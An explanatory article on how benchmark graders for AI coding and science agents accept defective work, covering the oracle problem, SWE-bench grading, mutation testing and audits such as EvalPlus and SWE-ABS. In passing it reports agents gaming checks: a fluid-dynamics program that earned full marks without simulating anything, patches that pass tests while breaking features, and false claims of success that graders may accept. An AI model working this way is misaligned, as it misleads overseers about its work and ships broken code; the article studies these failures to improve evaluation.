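# How tests and graders accept defective work in AI coding and science benchmarks

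## What a grader checks and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, run commands and edit code, and then submits its work. Researchers and companies compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score for each attempt. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and OpenAI also uses them to inform decisions about safety and deployment, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

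People do little of this scoring because having an expert read code or check a calculation is slow and expensive. Most benchmarks instead use an automatic grader, which is a program, a test suite or another language model that decides whether the work passes. Many papers call it a "verifier". The grader checks a stand-in for correctness, such as whether a set of tests runs without a failure. Defective work can still satisfy the stand-in. Passing defective work is called a false acceptance, and failing sound work is called a false rejection.

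### From instruction to verdict

Each task gives the agent an instruction that describes the job and an environment, usually an isolated copy of a computer system with the files and tools the job needs. The agent works in that environment and produces an artifact: a patch (a set of changes to existing code), a program, a data file, a figure or a report. The grader checks the artifact and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail. The benchmark's headline score is the percentage of tasks the agent passes.

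An agent's report of its work may not match what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes graders automatically. They note that a grader checks only the evidence an attempt leaves behind. If that evidence consists of the agent's messages, a false claim of success can pass. A grader may also miss requirements that the task's text leaves out. For example, if only company policy says that a customer must confirm a refund first, a grader written from the instruction alone will not check for the confirmation.

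*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound score. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The paper reports that τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, violates task validity. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a competent agent would read the rules and leave the ticket unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses also left the ticket unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks.

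### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench is the coding benchmark that researchers have audited most closely, and many later ones copy its procedure. It uses issues and pull requests from GitHub, a site that hosts code. An issue is a bug report or feature request. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it.

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They split each one into a test patch, which contains the changes to the tests, and a gold patch, which contains the other changes and serves as the reference solution. They ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch, and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to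 passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

An attempt at one of them runs as follows:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It gets neither the new tests nor the gold patch.
2. The agent edits the code, and its edits become the patch to be graded.
3. The grading program restores a clean copy of the old repository, installs it, and adds the developers' test patch and then the agent's patch.
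4. The program runs the test files that the test patch touches and records the result of each test.
5. The program compares the results with two lists. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the issue is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they check whether older features still work.

Every test on both lists must pass, and a missing test counts as a failure. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the official evaluation service gives the same verdict to a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else, and a submission with no valid patch.

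The grader does not compare the agent's code with the gold patch. This lets an agent solve the issue in its own way, which is a strength of the design, but it also means the grade depends entirely on the tests. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so often only one test checks whether the agent fixed the issue. The grader also skips every test file that the original pull request left unchanged, even when the agent's patch affects the code those files cover (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*).

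The same tests can be too demanding. Zhang and colleagues recount that in 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and 68.3% were discarded overall. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from those that were left. Some faults remained after the screening. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tests that call functions first created in the gold patch, since an agent cannot guess their names. Yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the code checker Pylint whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so many valid fixes fail with an import error. In another task, from the algebra library SymPy, the instruction describes only one of the three issues that the original pull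 request fixed, but the tests cover all three.

SWE-Bench Pro is a later, harder benchmark with the same two kinds of tests. OpenAI found that some of its tests reject correct work because they enforce unstated details, while others have such low coverage that incomplete fixes can pass. OpenAI attributes much of the excessive strictness to the fact that developers wrote the tests to validate one specific change rather than to define what any acceptable solution must do.

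Other kinds of work need other graders. In *gwBenchmarks* (2026), a set of gravitational-wave astronomy tasks, fixed code outside the agent's writable workspace runs the submitted artifact on validation data and computes an error measure, such as the mismatch between waveforms. For a written report, the grader is often a model judge, which is a language model that marks the text against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) notes that this method has spread in fields where exact checks cover only part of the work.

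### The oracle problem

All these graders depend on someone having known what the right output was. In software testing, this difficulty is called the oracle problem. The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden's work in 1978 and means a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour in a program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the problem as the challenge of telling the desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be wrong.

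A tester can easily check a program that squares numbers by feeding in a million values of *i* and comparing each output with *i*². A tester can also generate a million inputs for an airflow simulation, but has no list of correct outputs to compare the results with.

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where their information comes from. It can come from a formal specification or a related artifact, such as an earlier version of the program. Some faults, such as crashes, are obvious without either. When none of this is adequate, the last source is a person who knows what the program is for. SWE-bench combines these sources. Its pass-to-pass tests use the old version's behaviour as a standard, while its fail-to-pass tests cover what the developers who fixed the issue thought worth checking.

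The survey also defines the two grading errors formally. Let *G* be an imaginary oracle that is always right, *D* the tester's actual oracle, and *a* the behaviour under test. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right, *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), which rules out false acceptances. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right, *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), which rules out false rejections. Neither property is useful alone, since a grader that fails every artifact is sound and one that passes every artifact is complete. Barr and colleagues hold that test oracles cannot in general have both properties, and that *G* is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics, which are useful for making decisions but sometimes wrong.

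### Four standards of "correct"

*G* is ambiguous before anyone tries to compute it, because "the right answer" has at least four meanings in this field.

An artifact may satisfy the written specification by doing what the instruction asks. It may match the reference solution's behaviour or numbers. An expert may accept it, as a maintainer does when merging a patch. A research result may also be scientifically valid, which requires the method to support the claim, regardless of the final number.

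One small patch shows how these can differ. SymPy's `Point2D` object represents a point in the plane and rejects imaginary coordinates. A user reported that, with automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" for the valid point (1, 2). Wang and colleagues traced the error to the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. In this mode, the function returned something that Python treats as true for any input, so the check raised the error every time. The developers corrected the check so that it tests whether the imaginary part is non-zero. An agent called CodeStory instead made the code skip the check whenever automatic evaluation is off.

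CodeStory's patch stops the crash and passes the benchmark's tests. It also meets the written specification, since the issue, read literally, requires nothing more. But when a user enters a truly imaginary coordinate with evaluation off, the patched code returns an invalid point, while the developers' reference solution raises an error. Wang and colleagues judged the patch incorrect. Their verdict seems right, since the patch breaks a rule stated in the bug report's error message. In program repair, such a patch is called plausible, meaning that it passes the validation tests, whether or not it is correct.

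Matching a reference answer isn't a final standard either, because the reference may be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists such errors as a separate category of benchmark defect, covering faulty logic, mishandled data and mismatched formats. A reference may also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

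Scientific validity is the hardest of the four to put in a test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) documents a fluid-dynamics task in which a 134-line program with no computational grid received full marks without simulating a fluid. It satisfied the numerical check by evaluating the exact solutions printed in the specification, and it set one diagnostic, the divergence, permanently to zero. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, makes the general point that checks inherited from coding certify that a program behaves as a test requires, whereas research needs equivalence to a claimed scientific result. Expert acceptance does not settle every case, because experts can disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and market scans and scientific papers are held to different standards.

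### Counting the errors

After an auditor chooses a standard and applies it to every artifact, they can count the grader's errors. In an invented example, agents submit 100 artifacts, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader passes | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| Grader fails | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The benchmark reports a score of 73%, which is 13 points above the true rate of 60%. This difference can be called the "proxy-to-truth gap", though that is not an established term. It equals the 16 false acceptances minus the 3 false rejections, so the two kinds of error can cancel out. If the grader had rejected 16 correct artifacts instead of 3, the score would have been exactly 60%, even though 32 of the 100 verdicts were wrong.

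The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong artifacts that the grader passes, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct artifacts that it fails, here 3 out of 60, or 5%. The share of accepted artifacts that are wrong is 16 out of 73, or about 22%.

*f* is easily confused with the share wrong among accepted because both have the same 16 artifacts in the numerator. *f* divides them by all the wrong artifacts, so the grader accepts 40% of wrong work. The share wrong among accepted divides them by all the accepted artifacts, and the result, 22%, shows how far to trust a pass. This share changes with the agent even if the grader's error rates stay fixed. If a weaker agent produces 20 correct artifacts and 80 wrong ones, the same grader passes 19 of the correct and 32 of the wrong. Then 63% of the accepted work is wrong, while *f* is still 40%.

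Published audits often report only one of these numbers. Wang and colleagues started with patches that had already passed, so their percentages of incorrect patches are shares of accepted work and do not measure *f*. The term "false positive" usually means a wrong artifact that passes, but some authors use it for a correct artifact that a test flags as faulty.

A grader's *f* also depends on which wrong artifacts it meets. Zhang and colleagues tested graders on SWE-bench Verified with both an empty patch and the gold patch with one of its added lines removed. A test suite that rejects every empty patch may still accept many patches that lack a single line. *f* also depends on the standard used to decide what is correct. CodeStory's patch is correct by the literal wording of the issue but wrong by the developers' behaviour.

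Training-data contamination is a different fault and is not in the table. A model that saw the gold patch in training may submit correct code, and the grader is right to pass it, even though the score overstates what the model can do on an unfamiliar problem. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested had seen the gold patch for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks in training.

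## Why unit tests pass incorrect code

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on an input the test's writer chose, then checks the result with an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. A suite of unit tests tries a few of the usually enormous number of possible inputs and checks a few properties of each output. A program can give wrong results on all the other inputs and still pass.

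### A median function with full coverage

The median of a list with an odd number of entries is the middle entry once the list is in order. This Python function leaves out the sorting:

```python
def median(xs):
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

Suppose a `median` function returns the middle entry of a list without sorting the list first, and its test suite has two tests, `median([1, 2, 3]) == 2` and `median([5]) == 5`. The function passes both because both lists are already in order. On `[3, 1, 2]` it returns 1, but the right answer is 2.

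Developers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Here the coverage is 100%, since the function has one line and both tests run it. But coverage only measures whether a line ran, not whether its result would be correct on other inputs. It also can't reveal the step that the programmer left out here, because it counts only lines that exist.

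A test suite can miss a fault in four ways. One is leaving some inputs untested, and small changes to the example illustrate the other three.

The tests may never run the faulty code. Suppose a longer version of `median` has a separate branch for lists with an even number of entries. Neither test uses such a list, so neither can detect an error in that branch. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found the same problem in a library that an agent had delivered. When they disabled part of the library, all 29 relevant tests still passed because they ran only a demo with its own copy of the code.

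A test's assertion may be too loose. For example, a test could call `median([3, 1, 2])` and assert only that the result is one of the list's entries. The test runs the faulty line on an input that exposes the bug, but it still passes when the function returns 1 instead of 2.

A fix may also break another part of the program. Suppose a programmer fixes `median` by calling `xs.sort()`, which reorders the original list, and then returning the middle entry. Every test of `median` passes, including one on `[3, 1, 2]`. But if another part of the program plots the same list as daily temperatures, the plot will run from the coldest day to the warmest. SWE-bench can miss this kind of damage because it skips unchanged test files, and Wang and colleagues found accepted patches that fail the skipped tests.

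### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches mistakes by deliberately adding them to correct code. A tool makes one small change, such as replacing `<` with `≤`, and runs the suite on the altered copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, and the suite would also pass a submission with the same mistake. Timothy Budd described the technique in a 1980 work at Yale.

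The correct median function for lists of odd length is `sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]`. The table shows the outputs of this function and four mutants, with wrong results in bold.

| Change to the correct function | [1, 2, 3] | [5] | [3, 1, 2] | [9, 7, 1, 3, 5] |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Leave out the sorting | 2 | 5 | **1** | **1** |
| Divide the length by 3, not 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | **3** |
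| Take the next entry along | **3** | **error** | **3** | **7** |
| Sort from largest to smallest | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The original two tests kill only one of the four mutants, despite their full coverage. Adding `[3, 1, 2]` kills the mutant that doesn't sort, and adding the five-entry list kills the one with the wrong divisor. The last mutant sorts in reverse, which leaves the middle of an odd-length list unchanged, so no test can kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. Someone therefore has to check whether a surviving mutant is equivalent before counting it as a gap in the tests.

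### What program repair found

Researchers in automated program repair, which tries to fix bugs without a programmer, ran into this problem before language models could write useful code. A "generate-and-validate" repair tool edits the faulty program, runs its test suite, and keeps the edit if the tests pass. One such tool, GenProg, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in open-source C programs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools. They recompiled each patched program, ran it on the test suite's inputs and counted the patch as plausible only if every output was correct. This was a stricter condition than passing the tools' own test scripts. They then studied each plausible patch to see whether it fixed the defect.

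| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only remove functionality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of GenProg's patches gave wrong output even on the test suite's own inputs, mainly because the checks were loose. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number a program returns to signal whether it ended normally. Of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg had accepted, 137 gave wrong output on those inputs. For the PHP language, GenProg ran the test script on the newly patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could crash the script itself, and GenProg counted some of these crashes as passes.

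The plausible patches failed for a different reason. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made that test pass. In one libtiff defect, a check for integer overflow fired when it should not. One test exposed this fault, but no test checked that it caught real overflows. The tools removed the check, which reopened a security hole that lets a remote attacker run code.

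Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to test how well deletion alone would do. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Passing these test suites was therefore poor evidence that a tool could repair anything. The researchers then fixed the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none.

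In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used one test suite to build patches and another to judge them. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from a university course, including one that finds the median of three numbers. The instructor had written one suite from the assignments' specifications. The researchers made the other mostly by running KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to reach every branch of a program, on the instructor's solutions.

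GenProg and RSRepair found patches that passed the instructor's tests for nearly 60% of the programs they tried, but the median patch passed only 75% of the KLEE tests. A patch that fails any valid test is wrong, so this implies that at least half of the patches were wrong.

Patches built to pass the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built to pass the instructor's tests did on the KLEE tests. The KLEE tests reached every branch of the instructor's solution, but a student's program may contain branches that the instructor's lacks, and the tests may not reach those.

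These error rates do not carry over directly to today's benchmarks. The repair tools ran the tests repeatedly as they searched, so they could find almost any gap, whereas an agent on SWE-bench does not see the tests that grade it. But overfitting to tests is not limited to tools that search blindly. The students also wrote fixes that passed one suite and failed the other, though they saw only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed.

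### Wrong programs in contest datasets

AlphaCode writes programs for coding contests, where a program must give the right output on hidden tests within a time limit. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, checked whether the tests in existing datasets were good enough to measure it. For each dataset, they picked 50 problems that one of their models had "solved" and examined one accepted program per problem by hand.

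| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Accepted programs that were wrong or too slow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests before added tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

Li and colleagues call the figures for wrong programs "false positive rates", but they are the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not *f*. They are also rough, since 4% of 50 is two programs.

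These figures also depend on the number of attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass the tests. The model made 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem. The low figure for CodeContests is therefore more impressive than it looks, and the 60% for APPS would overstate the errors in a benchmark that allows one attempt.

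The team added tests to its own dataset, CodeContests, by altering existing test inputs, for example by changing numbers or swapping characters. It ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. It also dropped problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same answer, because a program that always prints "YES" could pass every test if that answer was "YES".

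The added tests were less effective at catching slow programs, and 42% of the accepted programs in the final dataset were correct but too slow. One likely reason is that Codeforces, the contest site that supplied many of the problems, does not display test cases longer than about 400 characters in full. It takes large inputs to expose a slow algorithm.

### EvalPlus and HumanEval

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks that became a standard measure of code-writing models. Each task gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to such benchmarks. For each task, ChatGPT proposed about 30 inputs, and a program altered these to make about 1,000 more. EvalPlus runs the model's code and a reference solution on every input and compares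 the outputs. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per task, up from 9.6.

One HumanEval task asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's code sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, a Python data type that does not keep order. The result happened to be sorted for all of HumanEval's inputs, but not when both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

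Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost all the scores fell. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models solved in one attempt.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |

About 14% of the GPT-4 programs that had passed HumanEval failed the new tests in HumanEval+. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, which had tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval, and Phind-CodeLlama, which had trailed it, both scored higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval+.

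The evidence for the new ranking is weaker than the evidence for the fall in scores. WizardCoder-CodeLlama leads ChatGPT by two tasks. In the paper's scores averaged over many random attempts, Phind-CodeLlama ranks first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder-CodeLlama third on both sets of tests. But that comparison is uneven, because the researchers tried four randomness settings for the open models and one for ChatGPT.

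A further experiment kept the original tests and compared ways of choosing which others to add. With just enough added tests to run every branch that the full suite runs, GPT-4 still scored 86.0, so branch coverage accounted for about a fifth of its fall. Choosing tests that rejected the same mutants (programs with small artificial changes) as the full suite lowered the score to 82.9. Choosing tests that rejected the same wrong programs from other models lowered it to 78.7, with fewer than 14 tests per task. Models' real mistakes were therefore the best guide to useful tests. Mutants were only a partial substitute, and for some weaker models, such as StarCoder, they were no better a guide than coverage.

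Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999. A test that took its expected answer from this checker would fail a correct program. The researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions. For 83 tasks, they also specified which inputs are valid, so that no program would fail on an input its task does not cover.

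Later researchers have kept using HumanEval, often with the extra tests. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which describes a family of code models, gives scores on the original and extended versions of both HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of Python tasks. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) uses tasks from both sets to test how models revise code over a conversation. It grades the code with the EvalPlus tests because the original tests could pass wrong code. The extended version of MBPP has 105 tests per task, up from three.

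Adding many tests has limited benefit on harder problems. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, had a model write 64 programs for each contest problem. They ran the programs on a set of inputs and selected the program whose outputs most often matched those of the others. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the benchmark's own tests led to better selections than 64 random inputs. Few inputs separate a correct program from a subtly wrong one, and random sampling rarely finds them.

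The team then trained a model to search for an input on which two given programs disagree. On the Olympiad problems, the model's inputs led to better selections than the benchmark's inputs. On two other benchmarks, the model's inputs did slightly worse than the official tests but much better than random inputs. This experiment measures how well inputs help to pick a program, so it does not give a false acceptance rate. However, Ma and colleagues report that fixed contest test suites still accept wrong programs, and that their model can find inputs that expose them.

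### Why tests from pull requests make weak exams

People who write contest tests expect thousands of different programs, many of them wrong, while a developer who writes a test for a pull request has only two in mind: the old code and the fix they have just written. The developer's test only needs to fail on the old code and pass on the fix.

Suppose a user reports that `median([3, 1, 2])` returns 1. The developer adds the missing sort and a test that the answer is now 2. SWE-bench calls this new test fail-to-pass and the two older tests, on `[1, 2, 3]` and `[5]`, pass-to-pass. An agent could instead submit a patch that returns the mean. For all three test inputs the mean equals the median, so the patch passes, but on `[1, 2, 9]` it returns 4 instead of 2. The developer had no reason to test for this mistake, because their own fix did not make it.

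Such a test is adequate in its original setting. Qi and colleagues point out that human developers understand the wider application and want a correct patch, so a suite with limited coverage may be enough for them. Maintainers can also read a change before merging it. A benchmark that reuses the test as its only grader removes the safeguards of developer judgment and maintainer review.

OpenAI attributes much of the excessive strictness in SWE-Bench Pro to the same source, and the median example shows how it can arise. A function that sorts `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and takes the entry at position `len(xs) // 2` returns 3, while the usual definition of the median averages the two middle entries and gives 2.5. If the developer's test requires 3 and the issue doesn't mention lists of even length, the grader will reject a patch that follows the usual definition.

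Generating more tests from the developer's fix would catch the patch that returns the mean, but it could also add more arbitrary requirements like this one. Li and colleagues keep an input only when 30 correct solutions agree on the output, which would exclude `[1, 2, 3, 4]` if those solutions handled it differently. That rule works for contest sites, which have many correct solutions, but a pull request usually supplies only one.

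## How much incorrect code has passed SWE-bench

Several groups have re-examined patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and they estimate that between about 8% and 20% are wrong. These figures are shares of accepted patches, not values of *f*. Most of this work uses the 500 screened tasks of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has also audited the tasks in Verified and the later SWE-Bench Pro, and most of the faults it found cause tests to reject correct work.

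### Early checks by hand

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) report in *SWE-Bench+* that the share of the full set of SWE-bench tasks that systems could resolve rose from 0.17% to about 22% in less than a year. They read the passing patches from SWE-agent running GPT-4 and found that some were incorrect fixes. According to *UTBoost* (2025), Chen and Jiang found the same among the patches of ten leading agents.

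These checks showed that wrong patches were passing, but someone had to read each new agent's patches. Later studies used programs to search for the errors, and some produced tests that other researchers could reuse.

### Comparing patches with the developers' fixes

Wang and colleagues collected all the passing SWE-bench Verified patches from three agents: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands.

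The researchers first ran every test file in each repository, including the ones SWE-bench skips. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the developers' patch passed. They ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces, and reran the tests to exclude any with random results. This left 68 wrong patches out of 877, or 7.8%. One changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an older format and failed a test of the existing function that decodes that data. Without the wrong patches, the agents' scores fall by 4.5 percentage points on average.

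Of the published figures, 7.8% is the best supported because the projects' own developers wrote the tests. It is a minimum, since those tests have gaps too.

The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to look for further errors. It finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model, GPT-4o-mini, both the agent's patch and the gold patch, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

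A patch can behave differently from the gold patch without being wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, 6 fixed only part of it, 3 made unnecessary and harmful changes, and 2 contained plain mistakes, such as a reference to an undefined error type.

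The undecided cases arose because the issues left details unspecified. In one, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure as a Python object. A reloaded figure keeps its canvas, the object that draws it, with the developers' patch but not with CodeStory's. The issue does not specify whether it should.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the share of incorrect patches in their sample, 28.6%, held for all 260 patches, which gives about 74 incorrect ones. The full test suites had caught another 23 that PatchDiff missed, so the total is about 97 of 877, or 11%. The paper puts the resulting score inflation at 6.4 points in its main text and 6.2 in its abstract. The 11% estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were incorrect, the same calculation would give about 31%.

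### UTBoost: 26 tasks or 10

*UTBoost* describes how to use a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. Anyone can run these tests on later submissions. The paper also identifies parsing errors in the grading program, which reads test results from a text log.

Published counts differ on how many tasks with weak tests UTBoost found in Verified. The UTBoost paper reports identifying 26 tasks with insufficient tests and writing new tests for them. Zhang and colleagues also give 26 as the number of Verified tasks whose tests still accepted wrong patches. But *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) says that UTBoost strengthened only 10 of the 500 tasks, even though Boxi Yu and Pinjia He worked on both papers.

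The two numbers measure different things. The 26 are tasks whose original tests UTBoost found too weak. Yu and colleagues later ran UTBoost's tests on newer patches from the 30 agents ranked highest on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The 10 are tasks where the added tests rejected at least one of these patches that had passed before. An added test can fix a real weakness without rejecting any of these patches, if none of the 30 agents made the mistake it catches. This probably explains the difference, although the SWE-ABS paper does not discuss it.

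So 26 is the better count of weak tasks that UTBoost found, and 10 describes its effect on recent agents. SWE-ABS claims a 25-fold improvement over UTBoost by comparing its own 251 tasks with the 10. Compared with the 26, the improvement would be about 10-fold.

### How SWE-ABS adds tests

SWE-ABS addresses two of the gaps from the `median` example: code that no test runs and assertions that are too loose. It has a stage for each gap. The gold patch must pass every test in the final suite. GPT-5 wrote the tests in the main experiments.

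The first stage looks for code that the tests do not run:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and writes a broader set of tests.
2. GPT-5 reviews these tests and loosens any that demand details peculiar to the gold patch. For a task from the astronomy library Astropy, one test required an error message to match word for word. The revised test only looks for a few key words and the names of the columns involved.
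3. A program traces which lines in the same function or class influence the changed lines or depend on them, a technique called program slicing.
4. The program measures which of those lines the tests run, and GPT-5 writes more tests for the rest.

The second stage is a form of mutation testing. For each task, GPT-5 writes up to two altered versions of the gold patch, called mutants, which pass the original tests but are meant to be subtly wrong. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves the same as the gold patch. If a mutant that behaves differently passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a mutant that behaves the same fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

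One such mutant comes from another Astropy task. The library could read a type of data file only if its commands were in capitals. The fix was supposed to allow any mixture of upper and lower case, including in the word "NO", which marks missing data. The gold patch converts the word to capitals before checking it. GPT-5's mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it survived because the original tests don't include "No".

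Yu and colleagues ran the finished tests on all 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents and rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). These tests rejected at least one passing patch on 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%). The score of the top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Scores fell by 14.56 points on average.

All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of one another, so small differences were enough to reorder them. Another 29 models, which worked only through a command line, were also retested. Their original scores ranged more widely, from 8% to 74.4%. Most of these scores fell by a similar amount, but no model moved more than three places.

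The researchers also measured how much each stage contributed on Verified.

| Tests in use | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5's first set | 190 | 10.34 |
| With tests for code that had not run | 198 | 11.30 |
| With tests aimed at wrong patches as well | 251 | 14.56 |

GPT-5's first set of tests accounted for most of the tasks found. Searching for code that had not run added only eight, which fits the earlier finding from HumanEval that coverage is a poor guide to useful tests. The mutants added another 53. The process cost about $2.50 per task, so expense does not explain why benchmark tests stay weak.

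Yu and colleagues then applied the method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, using patches from 13 agents. On 97 of the tasks (64.7%), the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests, and the average score fell by 16.46 points. The share of such tasks was highest for Python, at 49 of 65, and lowest for TypeScript, at 2 of 11.

The paper's results support its conclusion that a benchmark can be hard and still have weak tests. They do not show that Pro's tests are weaker than Verified's, because the Pro sample includes only tasks that at least one agent had passed. The Verified figure covers all 500 tasks, including any that no agent passed and that therefore had no passing patch to reject.

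### Did SWE-ABS reject correct patches?

The paper defines an incorrect patch as one that passes the original tests but fails the new ones. The 19.78% figure is therefore accurate only if the new tests do not reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues checked this in several ways.

An inspection of the new tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the gold patch. In one of these tasks, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a certain type of value. The gold patch fixes the crash and also cuts the displayed value to 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention this limit, but a new test requires it.

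The researchers corrected the new tests for these 53 tasks by hand before calculating the main results. Nearly a quarter of the rejections come from these tasks, and excluding them lowers the total from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches.

The paper calls 53 out of 500 tasks a false-negative rate of 10.6%. This is a share of tasks, so it is not *r*. To estimate *r*, the researchers would have had to run the new tests on patches known to be correct.

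Two of the researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by cause. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to smaller categories such as wrong data types. Because they were classifying errors, their results are weaker evidence that the patches were wrong than a review of whether each patch was wrong at all would be.

The models' vote on whether a mutant behaved the same as the gold patch matched a human's answer for 98 of 100 mutants. The models did not vote on the agents' patches, which were graded by running the tests. A mistaken vote does harm when it leads GPT-5 to test for something that a correct patch need not do. The 98% agreement does not rule this out, because a mutant can differ from the gold patch in a way that the issue leaves open.

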